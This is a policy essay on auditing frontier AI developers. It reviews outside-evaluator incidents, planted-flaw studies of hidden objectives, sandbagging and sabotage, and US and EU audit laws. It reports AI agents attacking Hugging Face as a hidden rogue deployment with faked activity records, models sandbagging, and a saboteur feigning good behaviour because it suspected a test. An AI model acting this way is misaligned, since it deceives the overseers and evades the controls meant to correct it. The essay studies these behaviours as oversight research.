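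Outside evaluators have had accidents too. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a test of OpenAI models and found that attack code had ended up on the public internet, although the set-up did not work. OpenAI said the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The next day Irregular, a company that also tests models for OpenAI, reported a separate incident.

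Any estimate of the benefits of evaluations should subtract the damage they cause. Testing should continue despite the accidents, because an untested model could attack the same systems after its release, when many more people would be using it. But the accidents are a good reason to count an evaluator's own security as part of its competence. UK AISI contained its problem about an hour after noticing it, whereas OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing its agents the next day.

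### Repairs without a comparison group

Published reports show that outside evaluators found flaws, that developers fixed some of them, and that evaluators occasionally tested the fixes. The reports cannot show how much harm this prevented. Nobody has compared similar models with and without outside evaluation, and when developers fix a flaw before criminals find it, there is no record of the crimes it would have allowed.

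Even when safeguards clearly improve, it is hard to tell how much outside evaluators contributed. UK AISI found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But developers were also improving safeguards for their own reasons, and the comparison covers only two models. UK AISI has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

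Developers could at least show what outsiders add to their own testing. Suppose a company's team finds 10 attacks that defeat a safeguard, and an outside team, working separately, finds 7, including 5 that the company also found. Together they have found 12, 2 of which the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many attacks remain undiscovered. The outsiders found 5 of the company's 10 attacks, which suggests that they find about half of all attacks. If their 7 are half of the total, there are about 14 attacks, and 2 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss obscure attacks. This calculation would measure faults rather than harm, but it needs only two lists that developers and evaluators usually already have.

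A correct warning may also fail to prevent harm. In its May 2026 report on the four largest developers, METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating an attack that the company did not know about. METR had identified the general danger in time, but that did not prevent the attack. The incident doesn't fit METR's scenario exactly, and the warning may have led to precautions that prevented something worse.

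### Scoring companies on their promises

Other researchers check whether companies keep their published commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The promises included testing models before release and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The researchers turned the promises into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed.

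OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scores zero may still protect its weights well and say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The same ambiguity arose with New York employers that published no bias audit. A high score also does not mean that a company's models are safe. OpenAI led the ranking in 2025, and its models broke into Hugging Face a year later. The scores measure disclosure, though one incident cannot show that they are unrelated to safety. Comparing them with each company's incident record could mislead, because companies with better monitoring will also discover and report more incidents.

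### How independent are the evaluators?

A strict AI evaluator risks losing access even if it takes no money from developers, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat's old system risked losing the factory's fee. METR is unusually open about this. It writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its judgement calls while drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, but it stands by its conclusions. There is no sign that METR hid an important finding, but independence is supposed to remove this kind of pressure.

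OpenAI could also redact non-public information from that report. METR's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is a sensible safeguard, but readers have to trust the evaluator, which hopes to be invited back and so has a reason not to criticize the developer's redactions.

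One proposal is to place evaluators inside the companies for longer periods. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving them about as much access as the company's own risk teams have, and the right to publish. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. OpenAI has also pledged to embed outside evaluators.

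Critics fear that embedded evaluators would come to see the company's staff as friends. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a "recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, shares that concern but argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his point about access, because the researchers relied on conversations with OpenAI staff to understand their data and substantially revised their account after each return visit. More time inside the company would probably help evaluators find more, but whether they would report it as freely depends on who pays them, who can dismiss them and who settles disputes over redactions,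 and a company should not control all three.

Embedded evaluators might also see better behaviour from a model than other users do. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found in August 2026 that models gave more cautious answers when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. The differences were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had made this identification.

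Outside evaluators depend on employees speaking frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how safely they can do so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job.

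The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to punish a leak, even one to a trusted evaluator, but it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Nobody has measured such an effect, but it could occur even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed have good reason to say less.

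## Testing the auditors with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how often auditors find a known fault in an AI model, although they can't count the disasters that an audit prevented. In a planted-flaw test, one team trains a fault into a model, and a second team audits the model without knowing what the fault is. The detection rate is the share of flawed models that the auditors catch. If the test also includes sound models, researchers can calculate a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models that the auditors wrongly flag. Ordinary evaluations can't provide either rate, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find.

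### One hidden objective, four teams

The best-known test of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective based on reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

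Three successes in four attempts are consistent with any true success rate from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how often teams would find other faults.

Running the test with many more people would be difficult, because expert auditors are scarce and nobody can retake it once they know the answer. AI auditors don't have this problem, since researchers can restart them from the same point as often as they like. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent working alone solved the same test 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this test while developing the agents.

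A different agent held hundreds of conversations with test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. However, it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person still had to read.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained 14 behaviours into 56 models, using four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. Some behaviours show up all the time, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour.

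The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
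| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote a wide range of prompts and passed all the results to the auditor. Without the helper, the auditor often neglected the technique. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could have asked the audited model to continue raw text, it never did.

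Steering means adjusting a model's internal signals while it generates text. It made detection worse because the steered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

Detection also varied widely with the behaviour. Using chat alone, the auditor noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, the figures were 37 and 41. The detection rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. A claim that an auditing method "finds 58% of flaws" is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the flaws.

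Allowing ten guesses is generous, since anyone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could score 71% by naming ten of them without looking at the model. But Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which would probably find more. The underlying model also had quirks of its own, so the auditor could find a real problem and still fail the test.

### Accusing sound models

AuditBench has no sound models, so it can't show how often its auditor would raise a false alarm. Two smaller experiments can.

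*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. UK AISI, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, collaborated on the project. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and another team of three or four people tried to tell them apart. At first the auditors could question the models and examine their internals. In a second phase they could also train the models further to see whether hidden abilities emerged.

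In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign versions. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. One of the researchers, who also judges models in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models.

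| Test | Time allowed | Flawed models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, without training access | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging, with training access | 80 more person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage | 2 hours | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

The first phase of the sandbagging test went badly. The auditors wrote that they were confident only one of the five models should be released, and that model was one of the two sandbaggers. They also mistook odd but harmless behavior in some of the sound models for signs of sandbagging.

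Being able to train the models helped the auditors catch the sandbagger they had missed. After training on a single correct worked answer, it performed far better, which exposed the ability it had been hiding. But the auditors became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, which they had correctly flagged in the first phase. They ran out of time to try training on the task where that model was sandbagging, but later analysis suggests that they would have caught it if they had.

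The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. But training on the right task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

The saboteurs were much easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they did. Even so, the AI auditor working alone identified only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found them by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

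Neither experiment is large enough to give a reliable rate. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs, which had one team of auditors and only ten models, five of them from a practice round.

### What more access adds

The sandbagging test bears on an older argument about how much access auditors need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access.

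| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model inputs and read its outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word |
| White-box | Examine everything inside the model and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Study how the developer built and tested the model, including its data, code and internal test results |

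Their main argument against relying on questions and answers is that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but a thousand good answers don't prove that the next one will be good. The choice of questions also biases the result. A developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

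White-box access allows other kinds of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish between the two groups. If they don't, the model is much less likely to be pandering, even in conversations nobody has tested. White-box access also lets auditors train the model further, which can reveal dangerous abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed.

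Outside-the-box information mostly helps auditors decide what to test. If auditors know that an unrepresentative group supplied the training data, they can test for the biases that group is likely to have. They can also avoid repeating the developer's tests if they can see the results.

Developers worry that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could either analyze a model through an interface while it stays on the developer's servers, or work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do.

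The three best tools in *AuditBench* were all black-box, which seems to contradict the case for white-box access. Tools that looked inside the model raised detection from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than plain chat on models trained more strongly not to confess. But those tools only read or adjusted internal signals. The auditor could not use further training, the most useful method in the sandbagging test. The best black-box tools also needed more control over the model's input than many commercial chat products allow, so an auditor with an ordinary customer account might not be able to use them.

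The hidden-objective test supports Casper and colleagues more directly. Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internals and a search engine for the model's training data were key to its agents' success. The search engine is a form of outside-the-box access.

Together, the experiments suggest that wider access lets auditors find some faults they would otherwise miss, but doesn't help an auditor who lacks the time or skill to use it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it works on any kind of model and carries less risk than wider access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since both papers treat black-box testing as useful and allow for wider access.

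Newer methods may strengthen the case for letting auditors train models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that most existing detectors work only if the auditor already knows which behaviour to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to reveal hidden behaviours with a small amount of extra training, even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

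### What a flag or a clean report is worth

To judge how likely a flagged model is to be flawed, a regulator needs to know how common flaws are, even when auditors have good detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose auditors catch 75% of flawed models and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and one model in ten is flawed. Among 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
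|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 165 | 835 | 1,000 |

Flags are correct in 75 of 165 cases (about 45%), and clean reports are correct in 810 of 835 (about 97%).

The 97% is less impressive given that 90% of the models were sound before the audit. A clean report lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 10% to 3%. If half of all models were flawed, the same auditors' flags would be right 88% of the time, but their clean reports would be right only 78% of the time. Nobody knows how common hidden flaws are in frontier models, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

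When more than half of all flags are wrong, a flag is a better reason for a second audit than for an immediate penalty. If a second team with the same error rates checked the 165 flagged models, it would flag about 56 of the flawed ones and 9 of the sound ones, so about 86% of the models flagged twice would be flawed. But only 56 of the original 100 flawed models would fail both audits. The calculation assumes that the two teams make unrelated mistakes, but the same harmless oddity might mislead both.

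These error rates also weaken deterrence. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, mistakes multiply the incentive to comply by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65, so about a third of the incentive is lost. In the first phase of the sandbagging test, the auditors missed half of the flawed models and flagged all of the sound ones, which gives 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, but penalties based on audits that poor would be more likely to hit the developer of a sound model than the developer of a flawed one.

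### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a flaw through brief, narrow training, which can leave a compact trace inside the model. A flaw that develops throughout training might be spread more thinly. *AuditBench* reports hundreds of runs for each tool, but they cover only 14 behaviours, all chosen by researchers who could describe them in a sentence.

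Planted flaws can also be harder to find, because the people who plant them may be trying to beat the auditors. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it first. If a model developed the habit by itself, its plan might appear in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. Taylor and colleagues think their set-up best represents a dishonest developer who wants to fool evaluators, which is a less common problem than an honest developer who has missed something.

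Jordan Taylor, the sandbagging study's lead author, thinks auditors can usually find planted goals today if the model is aware of having them, but that current tests may be on "easy-mode" compared with future ones. This is a personal judgement, though it fits the results for overt sabotage better than those for sandbagging.

These tests also measure only whether auditors can find a flaw, not whether they would report it to a client who pays them. Gujarat's auditors failed mainly by not reporting honestly, which a laboratory exercise with no client would not have revealed. A field trial could test both detection and reporting by planting flaws in real audits.

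### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that more capable models are better at spotting artificial tests, which can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in real use.

OpenAI researchers have measured one case in which tests made models look worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did so less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

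The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they respected it only 23% of the time, presumably because they mistook it for part of an attack. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

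The opposite error is more dangerous. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of both deception and test recognition might appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but that guarantee may not hold for such a model.

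One of the planted saboteurs refused when asked to release another model without permission, but in its written reasoning it asked whether the request was a test and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues did not set out to create saboteurs that recognise tests, but they list doing so among the next steps for their research.

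Auditors may not be able to rely on such revealing text for long. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. A detection rate measured on one generation of models may therefore be too high for the next, so researchers would need to repeat planted-flaw tests as models improve.

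## Laws and proposals for auditing frontier developers

Legislators are passing laws that require outside checks of frontier developers before anyone has measured how well such checks work. The first American requirement that frontier developers have their safety practices audited, in Illinois, starts in 2028.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | First yearly state report on incidents due from 1 January 2027 |
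| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Enforcement of the law behind it from 2 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | In effect from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Criteria for approving auditors due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |
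| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | First compliance audits due a year after enactment |

### California's disclosure law

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It applies most fully to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

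An earlier version of the bill also required yearly independent audits from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the state's attorney general, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Legislators dropped the audits to meet opponents' concerns and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Developers must still disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

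Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition. One part, for example, covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' faked activity records might qualify, but a company could reasonably argue that they don't.

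### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois was the third state to pass a comprehensive law on frontier AI, after California and New York, and the first to require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the developer hire and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client, though even Gujarat's old rules had such a limit. The public will see at least part of each report, which is an advantage over Gujarat.

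The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and the Act's rules about publishing it, but not whether the framework is good enough. If a developer skips testing whether one of its models can help with biological weapons, it has broken a framework that promised to test every model, but not one that only promised to consider such tests. The audit could therefore encourage companies to promise less, although a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

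Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The Act does not mention tests of the models or interviews with staff. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on staff interviews.

The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish it with its own redactions. It can remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger security or public safety, but must explain each removal as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency get the redacted version and have no right under the Act to the full one.

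If the developer has violated its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the first fine would be less than a day's revenue, though bad publicity might cost more. The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who files a false report, and it does not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

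Illinois could fix some of these problems largely with existing methods. Large developers must already pay a yearly fee toward the state's cost of running the scheme. The state could collect the auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, as Gujarat did. It could also stagger the starting dates, so that some developers would go unaudited for a while and serve as a comparison group.

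### California's rules for auditors

California now regulates auditors of AI systems but does not require anyone to hire them. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in their reports. An audit that meets the state's standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

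From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must be on a public register. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), auditors cannot assess their own work, and a firm cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for what is being audited. An early draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

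The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and can then remove it from the register. New York's hiring law shows the weakness of relying on complaints. The auditor sends its report to the client, which is unlikely to complain that the report was too lenient.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set two levels of checks. A developer is large if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers would have yearly compliance audits much like those in Illinois, but the auditors would also have access to staff and systems, and the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

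Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Illinois audit does not assess adequacy in this sense, but adequacy is much harder to judge than what that audit covers.

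The process would run as follows.

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over the wording first.
2. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The verifier has another seven days to judge whether that is enough.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

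The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A temporary order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day. Of all the powers in these measures, the power to suspend is closest to the Gujarat board's power to cut off a factory's electricity, and it too applies only to the most extreme cases. A developer with mediocre safeguards would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the reporting and access rules. The bill itself sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, though regulations could add one.

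The bill also comes closest to a back-check, because it would let the department order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But these assessments would happen only when officials asked for them, and the bill does not require a different verifier to do them. Having a second verifier, chosen by the department, repeat a random share of assessments would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat.

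LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill's section on state law is aimed at California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, so passing the bill could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.

### The European code

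The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model and to have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for evaluators early enough and found none.

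The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it could use this power to check an outside evaluator's findings.

| | Who picks and pays the auditor? | Guaranteed access | Who reads the report? | What follows a bad finding? | Does anyone back-check the auditor? |
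|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No audit | None | No audit report; public sees the framework | Fine of up to $1 million for breaking the framework | No |
| SB 315 | Developer | Necessary documents | Public and state, redacted | Possible lawsuit and fine of $1–3 million | No |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Client, if it wants an audit | None | Client | Nothing automatic; possible evidence in court | Only investigations after complaints |
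| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Documents, staff and systems | Government in full, public redacted | Published advice; suspension if the risk is imminent | If the government asks |
| EU code | Developer appoints evaluators | Adequate access for the tests | AI Office; public may get a summary | Possible fine or restrictions under the AI Act | AI Office may run its own tests |

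Every measure that includes an outside check lets the developer choose who carries it out. The Gujarat experiment gives good reason to change this first.

### How sure can an auditor be?

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence in their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference explicit. A level describes how sure the auditor is of a conclusion, whether the conclusion is good or bad.

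| Level | Typical work | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months testing one system from outside, with some internal information | Standard tests found no glaring fault in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months of work with internal records, interviews and partial access to model internals | The company ran its tests as described, and the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
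| AAL-3 | Several years of full access and automated monitoring | The company has no undisclosed major training runs, and its main safety claims hold | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

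The levels are useful because an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer has many models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions than its public product. Even a flawless AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would have revealed nothing about the test environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An audit can also become outdated within weeks if the developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter.

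So far, though, the levels mostly describe how much auditors see and do. Nobody has measured whether an AAL-2 audit catches more faults than an AAL-1 audit. The auditors in the sandbagging test did badly at first even though they could examine the models' internals, a kind of access that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-3. Testing auditors at each level on models with planted flaws would show whether the more expensive audits find more of them.

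None of the laws specifies an AAL. An Illinois audit might combine the document review of AAL-2 with less model testing than AAL-1 involves. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pay for the audit. Illinois has the developer pay, so an audit there could not reach AAL-3, however thorough it was.

### Private auditors with something to lose

Supporters of private auditing point to accounting, where investors rely on company accounts partly because an audit firm has risked its reputation by approving them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. Private firms could also hire specialists whom governments struggle to attract, and change their tests as models change. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER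 Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice.

The flexibility is an advantage, because a law that had fixed its tests in 2024 would be nearly useless now. Competition is more worrying, since developers might prefer the most lenient verifier. Losing a licence is a serious threat, but a lenient verifier has to be caught first, and catastrophes are rare. Arthur Andersen, too, collapsed only after the fraud had happened. If a lenient verifier's client has a 2% chance each year of a failure bad enough to expose the verifier, there is about a 90% chance that the verifier will still not have been exposed after five years.

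Regular inspections of auditors would make it riskier for them to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. If that body repeated a random sample of audits, or planted faults for auditors to find, it could identify bad auditors before a disaster happened.

### Disclosure as evidence

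Another view is that governments do not yet know enough to write good safety rules. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, writing rules too early may lock in methods that don't work, but waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to publish their reasoning and report incidents, which gives later legislators information to work from. In the meantime, government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

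On this view, it is unfair to judge SB 53 only by whether it makes models safer this year. By themselves, the monitors in Surat had no clear effect on pollution, but the pollution market could not have run without them. SB 53 has also already influenced the laws in New York and Illinois. The Carnegie report accepts that California should go further than SB 53 and needs a stronger system for evaluating AI.

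The evidence will be useful only if it is accurate, and California's law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Officials can pursue false statements, and the law protects employees who report violations, but no outsider routinely compares a company's framework with what it does. If companies describe their practices too favourably, later rules will be based on inaccurate data. An early audit requirement would therefore serve the Carnegie report's purpose. The report also illustrates how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one author has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

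### Audits as a shield

Some critics fear that an audit will protect the company more than the public. A developer that is sued could show the jury a clean audit report, which SB 813 makes relevant evidence. This is reasonable if the audit was good, since a careful company should be able to show that it took care, but it is harmful if the company picked a lenient auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would shield developers from liability for critical harms if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

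Giving audited companies legal protection can cancel the benefit of better checking. Suppose an audit doubles the chance that a dangerous shortcut is found and penalized, from 0.2 to 0.4, but the protection that comes with the audit cuts the company's loss from 100 to 40. The expected loss from taking the shortcut falls from 20 to 16, so the company has less reason to be careful.

The FRONTIER Act shields the verifier instead of the developer. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a good argument for some protection, because without it a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm, and few would take the work. But the bill would also protect careless verifiers, so their main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.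 Making verifiers liable for negligence but capping the damages might keep firms in the market while giving them a financial reason to be careful.

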